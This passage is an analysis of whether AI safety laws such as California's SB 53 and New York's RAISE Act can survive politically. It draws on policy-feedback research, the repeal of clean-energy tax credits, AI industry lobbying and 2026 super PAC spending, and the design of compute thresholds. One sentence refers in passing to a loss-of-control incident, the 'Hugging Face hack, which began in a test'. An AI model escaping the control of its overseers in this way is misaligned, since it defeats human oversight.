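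*Limiting Policy Backlash* (Patashnik 2019) examines countermobilization, in which a policy provokes organized opposition to itself. People may mobilize because they expect to lose money, or because they think the policy shows contempt for their values or status. One of Patashnik's examples is American business, which organized politically in the 1970s in response to a great expansion of federal regulation. The Business Roundtable, a lobby of chief executives, dates from 1972. Patashnik thinks the policies most at risk are those that serve scattered or poorly organized people, such as consumers, because these people often lack both the motive and the means to fight that the policies' opponents have.

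Support for a policy can also fall when nobody has organized against it. Researchers on public opinion compare voters to a thermostat, which turns the heating off once a room is warm enough. In its simplest form the idea is

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is how much more it asks for. Suppose the public wants regulation at a level of 60 and has 40. R is then 20, and polls show strong demand for more. If the government goes to 55, R falls to 5, and at 70 it is −10, so the public now wants less. Its underlying preference has been 60 throughout. Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found responses of this kind to government spending in the United States, Britain and Canada, especially on issues that voters were paying attention to.

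If the share of Californians who want more AI regulation dropped after SB 53, that could mean the law had given them most of what they asked for, rather than that there was a backlash. The danger for the law comes later, because the public is nearly satisfied at 55 and satisfied people don't write to their representatives, while the companies that would prefer a level of 20 still have a strong reason to.

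### Investments that outlast the reasons for a policy

People often explain why outdated policies survive by saying that interest groups defend them. In their 1995 working paper *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris consider this explanation incomplete. If farmers are strong enough to keep a subsidy, they should have been strong enough to get it in the first place, so the explanation gives the subsidy's existence no role in its survival. For its existence to matter, having the subsidy must change what farmers are willing to do to keep it.

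Their answer is that companies invest to take advantage of a policy, and the policy is worth more to them once they have invested. The following example applies their model to invented numbers, in millions of dollars.

Suppose an auditing company can work in finance, where it earns 10 a year, or audit AI models, where it earns 17 if the law requires the audits and 6 if it doesn't. Retraining the staff for either kind of work costs 3. When the law is in force and the company does the audits, everyone else loses 13 to fees and delays. The audits no longer prevent any harm, because a better method of testing models has replaced them. The company can offer legislators campaign contributions, and they value a dollar of contributions exactly as much as a dollar of the country's total wealth.

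| | The law is only a proposal | The law exists and the company has retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Company's profit with the law | 17 − 3 = 14 | 17 |
| Company's profit without it | 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Most the company would pay for the law | 4 | 10 |
| Cost to everyone else | 13 | 13 |
| Net loss to the country | 9 | 3 |
| Result | The law fails | The law survives |

Legislators will support the law only if the contribution covers the country's net loss. In a fresh vote they would need 9, and the company would offer at most 4. Once the company has retrained, legislators need only 3, and the company would pay up to 10. The audits are useless in both columns, and the country would still gain 3 by dropping them. The company would pay 6 more after retraining, twice what retraining cost, because it has already paid to enter the business and would have to pay the same amount again to leave. If retraining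 cost nothing, the two columns would be identical and the law's history wouldn't matter.

The same model shows how persistence can prevent a useful law from passing. Suppose the audits do prevent harm worth 13 in their first year. Without the law, the country's wealth over two years is 10 + 10, or 20. With a law that ends after one year, it is 14 + 7, or 21. With a law that survives into the second year, it is 14 + 4, or 18. Legislators who know the law will survive should therefore reject it, even though a one-year version would leave the country better off. Coate and Morris call this "political failure".

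All of this depends on the assumption, which Coate and Morris call critical, that only the company can lobby. They justify it by saying that each citizen loses too little to bother organizing. If the people paying the 13 could also make offers, the useless law would fail in both columns. The assumption is reasonable for farm subsidies but close to backward for AI safety rules, where a few large developers pay most of the cost and are at least as well organized as any auditor.

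A developer's compliance spending has a weaker effect on its support for the law than the auditor's retraining does. Once the developer has built a testing team, repeal would save it only the running costs, so it has less reason to fight the law. It has a reason to defend the law only if the law also gives it an advantage, such as imposing the same costs on a rival that hasn't yet paid them.

### From pensions to safety rules

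Pierson's theory concerns programs that send people money, whereas a safety rule usually motivates its opponents more than its supporters. Suppose a rule costs five developers $20 million a year each and reduces risk for 40 million Californians by an amount worth $5 a year to each person. Its benefits total $200 million a year, twice its cost. But repeal would give five companies a large, certain gain and take something almost imperceptible from everyone else, so the rule would be easier to repeal than to enact.

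The benefit is also hard to see, even for someone looking for it. Nobody can identify the people who are alive because a disaster didn't occur, whereas a pensioner can point to a check. If a rule halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of avoiding one for ten years rises from about 82 percent to about 90 percent. A decade without a disaster is the most likely result either way, so opponents could fairly say that nothing had happened to show the rule was needed.

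Some regulations win people over. Surveys in France, Germany and the Netherlands found that smokers and nonsmokers became more supportive of smoking bans after the bans took effect. But anyone in a bar could smell the difference, while people can't perceive the benefits of a model evaluation so directly. A closer comparison may be the American rule of the early 1970s that new cars must not start until people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers faced the inconvenience every day but never saw the crash injuries they had avoided. Congress ended the requirement in 1974.

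State capacity probably carries over to AI governance better than the other channels do. An agency that inspects AI models will employ people who understand the work and believe in it, just as Social Security did. EconoFact notes that the tradable pollution permits of the 1980s left behind officials and administrative systems that later climate policies could use. But building this capacity takes time and staff, and New York's AI oversight office is still very new.

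### The clean-energy credits as a test

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was an unusually deliberate attempt to produce policy feedback. It gave tax credits to companies that built wind farms, solar farms and battery factories, and to people who bought electric cars. Democrats passed it without any Republican votes, but 85 percent of the investment and 68 percent of the jobs were expected to go to Republican districts. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate* describes this distribution as a political choice, meant to give businesses and workers in those districts a reason to protect the law.

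When Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress, some observers expected the Inflation Reduction Act's spending in Republican districts to help protect it from repeal. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) listed 32 House Republicans who might resist full repeal, based partly on how much money their districts received. *House Republicans' 'Big Beautiful Bill' Might Kill Jobs* (Elliott) reports that fourteen House Republicans did sign a letter asking their leaders to soften the cuts to the act.

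The House Republicans who had been expected to oppose the bill to gut the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) voted for it, including Buddy Carter of Georgia, whose district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs related to the law, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. Republicans held 17 of the 20 districts expecting the most investment from the manufacturing credit, and all 17 members supported the bill, The Spokesman-Review reported. President Trump signed it on 4 July 2025. CSIS considers it essentially a full repeal for wind and solar. Mother Jones' *The United States Sacrificed $35 Billion in Clean Energy Projects Last Year* (2026) blames both the new law and other measures, such as a freeze that stopped several wind projects.

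Local interests did win some concessions. Three Republican senators, Lisa Murkowski, Joni Ernst and Chuck Grassley, secured a later end date for the renewable credits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Energy bills could be big but not beautiful in GOP-led areas*. Credits for nuclear power and carbon capture largely survived, and Congress extended one for cleaner fuels, which benefits corn and soybean growers. These industries had lobbyists and Republican allies long before the 2022 law, so their success is stronger evidence that organized defenders help protect a policy than that the law could create new ones.

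#### What the studies found

Voters can reward a policy only if they notice its effects and connect them with the people responsible. *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) tested both steps with three national surveys of about 5,000 people in 2024. It compared respondents who lived near new projects with others in the same state who lived farther away. Those nearest were about six percentage points more likely to have noticed a project, but no more likely to hold the Biden administration responsible for it. *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* (DeSmith) reports that 49 percent of respondents nationwide credited their governor and 41 percent credited Biden.

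A likely reason is that voters heard about the projects mostly from people outside the White House. Gazmararian and colleagues collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects and found that governors commented far more often than the White House did. Republican governors commented on 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies thanked a wide range of officials, perhaps to stay on good terms with both parties. The survey question asked about clean energy in the respondent's state, which may have favored governors. The data rule out an effect larger than about seven points, but not a small one.

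Voting followed the same pattern. In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared counties that received clean-energy factories with similar counties that didn't, and found no gain for Kamala Harris in the factory counties in 2024. They also interviewed people near two Ford battery plants, in Michigan and Kentucky. The Kentucky plant promised one job for every 22 residents of its county.

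Nearly everyone interviewed valued the jobs, but most thought the plants would go ahead whatever happened to the federal credits. Local leaders said the money they needed was already in place. This finding fits poorly with Coate and Morris's model, in which a company that has invested in response to a policy fights to keep it. Here, people took the money already invested as a sign that they no longer needed the policy. In December 2025, Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

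Timing also favored opponents. Most of the plants' future workers didn't live nearby yet, or didn't know they would work there, so nobody could organize them. Neighbors who disliked the Michigan project already lived there, and in August 2024 they helped vote out three local officials who had supported it. Construction unions were an exception, since they understood the link to federal policy and came to public meetings, but they had few members in a farming area.

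The most encouraging evidence comes from *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir 2026). The law gave larger credits to areas that depended on fossil fuels and had unemployment at or above the national average, and the paper compares them with fossil-fuel areas where unemployment was lower. After 2022, support for requiring states to use a minimum share of renewable energy rose by 5 percentage points more in the areas with larger credits. Among Republicans who didn't identify strongly with their party, it rose by 10.5 points, from a base of about 50. Construction wages in these areas also rose by about 7 percent relative to the comparison areas, which may partly explain the increase in support.

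These results are compatible with the others because Balkir measured whether people liked renewable energy policy, while Gazmararian and colleagues measured whether they knew who was responsible for it. A moderate Republican in one of these areas could like the new wind farm and never learn that the local member of Congress had voted to end the credit that supported it. Galvin and Thurston describe the same gap with the Affordable Care Act, where Republicans who gained insurance became more supportive of the law but not necessarily of the Democratic Party. The clean-energy credits became more popular in the places they helped most, but they didn't gain a large enough constituency to protect them.

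#### Why the districts' interests lost

Better publicity might not have saved the credits. Congress never voted on the cuts separately, because Republican leaders put them into a bill that contained most of Trump's domestic agenda, and Carter defended his vote by praising the whole package. Defying the party could also be risky. Senator Thom Tillis announced his retirement during the fight over the bill, after Trump had threatened to find a primary challenger. A member with a battery plant in the district had to weigh losing the party's support against disappointing some constituents, who might not know whom to blame.

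The cuts also fell mainly on future projects, while companies that had already qualified could generally keep their credits. Pierson had noted that politicians who want to cut a program try to divide its beneficiaries and compensate those who matter most. The owner of a finished wind farm had invested heavily but had little to lose from the cuts, and might even gain if fewer competitors followed. In the auditing example, this would be like repealing the law for everyone except the company that had retrained, which would then have no reason to pay 10 to keep the law.

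Democrats did avoid a mass backlash by offering subsidies instead of imposing taxes. Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* points out that the credits provoked nothing like the Tea Party, the protest movement that fought the Affordable Care Act. Congress cut the credits anyway, so a policy needs defenders even if it avoids provoking organized opposition.

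Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that an earlier start would have changed much for the law, even though it was less than three years old when Congress cut it and the Affordable Care Act was seven when it narrowly survived. Their reason is that the plants they studied were already under way before the credits, and people didn't connect the two. Gazmararian and colleagues suggest that if green spending does create feedback, it will probably do so through organized interest groups, which can see how a policy affects them and have reason to lobby.

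The precedent is discouraging for AI safety rules. The clean-energy credits gave identifiable companies billions of dollars and still lost the votes of the members of Congress whose districts gained most, whereas a rule like SB 53 gives most people only a lower chance of harm. The comparison is imperfect because the credits cost the federal government a great deal of money, and Republicans wanted the savings to help pay for tax cuts. Safety rules cost the government very little, so a legislature short of money would save almost nothing by repealing them. Pressure for repeal would have to come from the companies that bear the cost or from politicians who object to the rules themselves.

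## The growth of the AI industry as a political force

The companies that pay for AI safety rules are growing fast, and they may become too powerful to regulate before lawmakers know what the rules should be. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes this as a race between lawmakers and a new interest group. The argument has four premises:

1. People learn what harm a new technology does mainly by using it.
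2. The more they use it, the larger the industry becomes.
3. As the industry grows, so does its political power.
4. The industry uses that power to block rules it dislikes.

By the time lawmakers have worked out the right rule, they may be unable to pass it. Asking the companies for help doesn't solve the problem, because although developers may know more than anyone about the harms, they hope to profit from the technology. Callander cites earlier work showing that it gets harder to get them to share what they know as competition increases.

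Suppose, to use invented numbers, that lawmakers would understand AI's harms once the industry earned $300 billion a year, but would lose the ability to regulate it against its will at $200 billion. They would lose that ability before they understood the harms, whether the industry took three years or thirty to grow that large, because their understanding and the industry's political power both depend on its size. Slowing the industry would help only if lawmakers could learn about the harms some other way. Otherwise they would have to weaken the link between size and power, which is the aim of Callander's remedies.

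### Why size might become power

Callander's account of that link starts from *The Logic of Collective Action*, in which the economist Mancur Olson explains why a small group with a lot at stake per member often beats a large group with more at stake in total. Take again a rule that costs five developers $20 million a year each and is worth $5 a year to each of 40 million Californians. If a successful campaign for repeal cost $10 million, a single developer would save money even if it paid for the whole campaign. A campaign to save the rule, at the same cost, would be worth twenty times that much to Californians as a whole. But none of them would pay more than $5 toward it, and each could hope that the others would pay instead. Following Olson, Callander advises predicting political outcomes less from polls than from the weight of the organized groups on each side.

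Such groups matter to politicians because they can deliver votes, and Callander names four things that determine how many:

- **Numbers:** how many voters work in the industry or in the businesses connected to it.
- **Message:** how sympathetic the public is.
- **Money:** how much the group can spend on campaigns and lobbying.
- **Coverage:** where its voters live, given how the electoral system counts them.

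Market success gives AI developers some sources of political influence more than others. A developer can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars but employ only a few thousand people, many of them around San Francisco, where congressional elections are rarely close.

Callander adds that the first companies to grow are also the first to gain political power, which they can use against later rivals by lobbying for standards that suit their own technology. Newcomers then have a reason to copy the established approach even if a different one would be better or safer.

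### Learning before the industry grows

The claim that people learn about harms mainly through use is only partly true of AI. Developers test models before releasing them, and people learned something about loss of control from the Hugging Face hack, which began in a test. Other harms depend on wide use. Nobody could have measured in a laboratory how many jobs AI would replace, or what years of talking to chatbots would do to children. Callander's argument is therefore stronger for these social harms than for the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses.

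Lawmakers have also been willing to act before they know the best rule. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait. California and New York have since passed AI laws that their sponsors expect to revise. An early law gives the state something to build on, although a stronger industry could later block improvements to it.

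The American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025 and by some measures had passed $100 billion in 2026 before the year ended, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by the campaign-finance watchdog Campaign Legal Center.

### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

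OpenAI and Anthropic started from a low base. According to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of the year, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. Google and Microsoft stayed at about $6.5 million and $5 million in the same period. Older technology companies with an interest in AI already had large lobbying operations in Washington. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in the first quarter, or more than one for every two members of Congress.

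Political spending has risen with market size, as Callander expected. But these totals are a poor measure of how much pressure lawmakers face to weaken safety rules, because the companies also lobby about chip exports, data centers and government contracts. POGO also notes that some of the companies favor more oversight of AI, so the totals combine spending by opposing sides.

### The rival campaign networks

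The split is clearer in election spending. Most of it passed through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had raised a very large sum and used it to punish politicians who wanted strict regulation and support friendly ones in both parties.

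Leading the Future, the first big AI political network, launched in August 2025. It wants a single national framework for AI in place of state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes defeating lawmakers who push tougher rules as part of the same goal. A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later to support stronger safeguards. A third set of groups, which *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) calls AI populists, tried to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who benefited from it.

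| Network | Main donors | Aim | Record in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Light regulation under one federal law | Lost the three competitive races that Gage lists |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for leading developers, backed by both parties | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
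| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI industry money toxic | Every candidate they targeted lost |

Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit associated with Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First network.

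Estimates of the total differ because they count different things. Gage puts spending on candidates at $72.3 million, using records up to 6 November. The Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million covers donations, including money that went to nonprofits or that the super PACs hadn't spent.

Election records show money on both sides of the fight over AI regulation. In Gage's figures, groups that favored stronger rules spent $44.4 million and Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Callander treats the industry as a single interest group, but it wasn't one in 2026. Critics suspect that large developers support regulation for their own advantage, but a legislator who wanted to regulate AI could still find financial support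 in the industry.

#### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a New York state legislator and coauthor of the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge counts slightly less, $21.3 million from both networks combined, out of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

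Other legislators could draw opposite conclusions from this. Bores, an author of an AI law, attracted millions of dollars in opposition and lost. But he also attracted nearly twice as much money in support, and Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, so the voters didn't choose an opponent of regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores told The Intercept the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

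The networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with more than $20 million in the bank. Observers Sledge interviewed thought the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI had become.

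### What happened in November

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans the network supported also lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina.

The Democrats Public First backed did well, including Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53, who won a seat in Congress. The network had also backed Republicans to make AI safety a bipartisan concern, but most of them lost. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was an exception.

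The AI populists appear to have the best record, with eleven wins in eleven attempts, though this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nearly all of their targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the swing to the Democrats.

A candidate's party predicts these results better than the source of the money. In a Florida House race, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, beat a Republican backed by Public First. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, that race and several of Public First's other defeats would be hard to explain. Gioino (2026) points out in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that big donors with no particular interest in AI also did badly that night.

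#### Separating AI money from crypto money

News coverage often combined the political spending of the crypto and AI industries. The technology writer Molly White's headline figure of $250 million, for example, covers both. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) attributes about $170 million of that to crypto. Crypto groups spent $64 million trying to defeat the Democrat Sherrod Brown in the Ohio Senate election, which he won. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White calculated on the morning after the election that the two industries had put $74.7 million behind the losing side in competitive races. Most of that was the crypto money spent in Ohio, so the AI industry's opponents can't fairly cite the whole sum as a defeat for AI money.

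White also explains why super PACs can boast of high success rates after an election like this. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Small gifts to near-certain winners raise a super PAC's success rate and may earn it some goodwill. Leading the Future's spending on safe seats probably had the same effect, so its losses in three close races don't show that it lacks allies in the new Congress.

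#### How each side reads the result

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future replied that it had always planned to compete over several elections and that 2028 would be the real test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Journalists disagree about whether AI helped decide the 2026 midterms. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victory partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology, and Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) attributes it partly to anger over data centers. Hashim, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), thinks AI did not decide most people's votes outside some local contests. An NBC exit poll that Gage cites found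 that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. But people tend to say an issue matters when asked about it, and this question combined two issues. The pattern of results by party fits Hashim's view better.

Hashim nonetheless expects Congress to pass strong legislation on the most powerful models in early 2027, partly because members will be less afraid of the industry's super PACs. This seems plausible. A super PAC can influence hundreds of politicians it never spends against, but only if they believe it could end their careers, and a few public defeats can weaken that belief. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, and the fear could return if the super PACs have one well-funded success in 2028.

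### The opponents that growth created

Callander writes much more about how growth strengthens the AI industry than about how it strengthens the industry's opponents. A larger industry needs more data centers, which people can see from their homes and blame for their electricity bills. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. In November, voters in ten states voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Many people also fear losing their jobs to AI, and POGO mentions worries about learning loss in schools and about isolation.

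In Callander's terms, the industry had plenty of money but was weak on message and numbers, and its coverage had become a liability. Having factories in many districts usually helps an industry, because members of Congress want to protect local jobs. The AI industry had data centers in many districts, but much of the local population wanted to be rid of them. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) attributes the late spending on Graham to an industry desperate to keep its allies in a hostile climate.

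This opposition also avoids part of the problem that Olson described. A family that lives next to a proposed data center has much more than $5 at stake, knows who is responsible, and can organize with its neighbors. Where a ballot measure is available, opponents can win without persuading a legislature.

The industry's political power therefore doesn't have to rise steadily with its revenue, and lawmakers may get another chance to regulate it after they seem to have left it too late. It is less certain how long that chance would last. The anger might fade if electricity prices fell or developers built elsewhere, and the companies would still have lobbyists in Washington.

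#### Whether the anger supports safety rules

Very little of this opposition is about catastrophic risk. It includes concerns about electricity bills, layoffs and what chatbots say to children, none of which SB 53 addresses. Limits on data centers do not require developers to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and a voter could support every local measure on the ballot without having an opinion about safety frameworks.

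Some people see a broader mandate. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed guardrails on AI and that her party shouldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Transformer, which published her essay, also ran a poll under a headline saying that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. A slowdown would affect frontier models directly, though voters who want one may be thinking mostly of their jobs.

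*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) gives a reason to expect other kinds of AI rules before rules to prevent disasters. Voters will judge the Democrats in 2028 on whether AI policy has changed their daily lives, and the party's winning candidates have little consensus on what that policy should be. Voters would notice lower electricity bills but not a smaller chance of a disaster, for the same reasons that make a safety rule hard to defend once it exists. Legislators with limited time could easily spend it on utility prices and child safety.

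The anger may do more for safety rules indirectly. Hashim expects companies to soften their opposition because they don't want to upset the new Congress, and a developer facing calls for a moratorium on data centers might accept mandatory testing as the milder option. Safety advocates could also get their provisions into a larger bill that voters want for other reasons. Either way, the rule would pass with the help of people who don't care much about it and would be unlikely to notice if a later Congress removed it.

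### From bipartisan to party-owned ground

Rules also depend on which party supports them. In the early 2020s AI was not clearly a Democratic or a Republican issue. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, 76 percent of Democratic state legislators and 70 percent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and the parties were about equally willing to require companies to assess the risks of some AI products. But two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, and support for building the government's own expertise in AI was 31 points lower among Republicans.

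Only about 2 percent of the legislators the researchers contacted replied. To see how legislators acted as well as what they believed, the researchers also studied the debates behind four state laws. They identify four things that can turn AI into a partisan issue: how legislators define the problem, what policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which existing area of policy the bill resembles.

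Idaho's legislature took up AI in 2019 through a bill about software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill first required proof that the software was free of bias, and legislators argued about whether racial bias was a real problem. Once the sponsor dropped that requirement and asked only that the public be able to inspect the software, the bill passed unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business to the software, had helped write the bill.

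In Illinois, by contrast, regulation of AI in hiring lost some Republican support. A 2019 law, backed by both parties, required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. In 2021 Democrats proposed that some employers also report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. The new duty carried no penalty, but a bloc of Republicans voted against it.

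Colorado's experience suggests that this drift isn't inevitable. A 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, with insurers on one side and civil rights groups on the other. A year later, a tougher law on facial recognition won some Republican votes. Academics were the largest group of witnesses, and only two people testified against the bill. It covered schools as well as the police, which made the debate less like an ordinary argument about crime.

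Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for such agreements has since narrowed, as AI became tied to issues that one party already owned and developers' lobbying became better coordinated. Their data end in 2022, so they don't cover these later changes. More recent evidence is mixed. Newsweek rated members of Congress from one (AI skeptics) to five (AI boosters). Rouhandeh reports average ratings on data centers of 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats, but no clear party divide on most other AI questions. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes how hostility to AI has brought together Senator Sanders and Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

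The midterms may have widened the partisan divide in Congress, even though Republican voters also turned against data centers. Public First had tried to elect Republicans who would support safety rules, but most of those candidates lost. If Congress passes a strong AI law in 2027, most of the votes for it will probably come from Democrats.

That would matter when power changes hands. Suppose a law supported by only one party has a 50 percent chance of surviving each time the other party takes control, while a law supported by both has a 90 percent chance. After three such changes, the first law would have about a 13 percent chance of still being in force, and the second about 73 percent. These numbers are invented, but the fate of the clean-energy credits, which passed without a Republican vote, shows the risk of relying on one party's support.

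Democrats dominate the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois, so a change of party there is a remote threat to state AI laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The larger danger is that Congress will override these laws. A Democratic Congress may be less inclined to do that on the industry's terms, but if Republicans come to see state AI laws as Democratic projects, the laws could be at risk the next time Republicans control Washington.

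A mild law can delay this conflict. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which some Democrats accept a weak law as a first step toward a stronger one and some Republicans accept it as a way to avoid one. SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, can attract both groups, but only until someone proposes the next step. California's legislature already proposed one in September 2026, standards for outside audits. If Illinois is a guide, adding even a modest duty can drive away some of a law's earlier supporters.

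## Compute thresholds

Supporters of a compute threshold can argue that it sustains itself, because a duty that falls on fewer companies is likely to have fewer opponents. Very few developers can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so a law with that threshold burdens a handful of rich companies and spares the rest of the industry, which has no reason to join a campaign for repeal. The law is also easy to apply. A developer can estimate how many operations a run will use before training starts, and an inspector can compare that figure with the number of chips and the hours they ran.

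A compute threshold works only if it continues to cover the same kinds of company and model. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train models above the threshold. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which doesn't count as training. In distillation, a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one and gains much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

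A fixed threshold can therefore fail by starting to cover smaller companies, which may organize against it, or by missing dangerous models, so that people who wanted protection stop defending it. Most of these changes would happen without any law, so they aren't quasi-parameters in Greif and Laitin's sense. The law contributes to its own decline only through how people respond to it, for example when a developer designs a model to stay just under the threshold.

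### The clauses compared

| Law or draft | Training operations | Company test | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, as a presumption | None | European Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Legislature, after yearly advice |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Legislature, which last rewrote the definition in March 2026 |
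| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Legislature |
| House draft, June 2026 | As in California | Over $500 million in revenue for the framework duty | Not yet law |

The senators negotiating a separate bill have not introduced it, so it has no settled threshold to compare.

The EU's threshold is the easiest to change because the Commission can do it by delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power the law has given it. Maldonado notes that the AI Act names improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to use this power. But the Commission has to decide to act, and the threshold was still 10²⁵ in October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*. The threshold also matters less in the EU, because the law is aimed at models that match the most advanced ones and only presumes that a model above 10²⁵ is one of them. The developer can rebut that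 presumption by showing that the model is less capable.

California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new compute threshold. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, it must consider whether a developer could know before training that the law would apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the result. It must also follow a federal definition where doing so fits the law's purposes.

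New York's RAISE Act originally guarded against both kinds of failure. It applied only to models whose computation cost at least $100 million, which excluded companies that crossed the compute threshold cheaply, and it also covered distilled models. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions to match California's wording. This gave developers a uniform rule across the two states, but New York now depends much more on a single compute threshold staying accurate.

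None of these laws makes the threshold change automatically. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reviewed how prominent AI frameworks provide for their own revision and found that they don't specify what information should prompt a change. The paper doesn't treat this as necessarily a defect, since nobody can foresee every contingency. But without a specified trigger, someone has to start a political argument each time the threshold goes out of date.

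### What 10²⁶ operations cost

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. If the cost fell by 30 percent a year, the same run would cost about $23 million after five years.

Epoch AI estimates a somewhat slower rate. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch finds that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 37 percent a year, so a fixed amount costs about 27 percent less each year.

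| Size of run | Cost at the start | After five years, falling 27% a year | After five years, falling 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | $2.9 million | $2.3 million |
| 10²⁶ | $139 million | $29 million | $23 million |

The starting figures are about right for recent models. Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $50 million at these rates. Dario Amodei has said it cost "a few $10M's to train". Doubling the rent would double the estimated cost, and doubling the chip's useful speed would halve it. None of this includes salaries, data or failed experiments, so a company with $29 million to spend in five years might not be able to build such a model.

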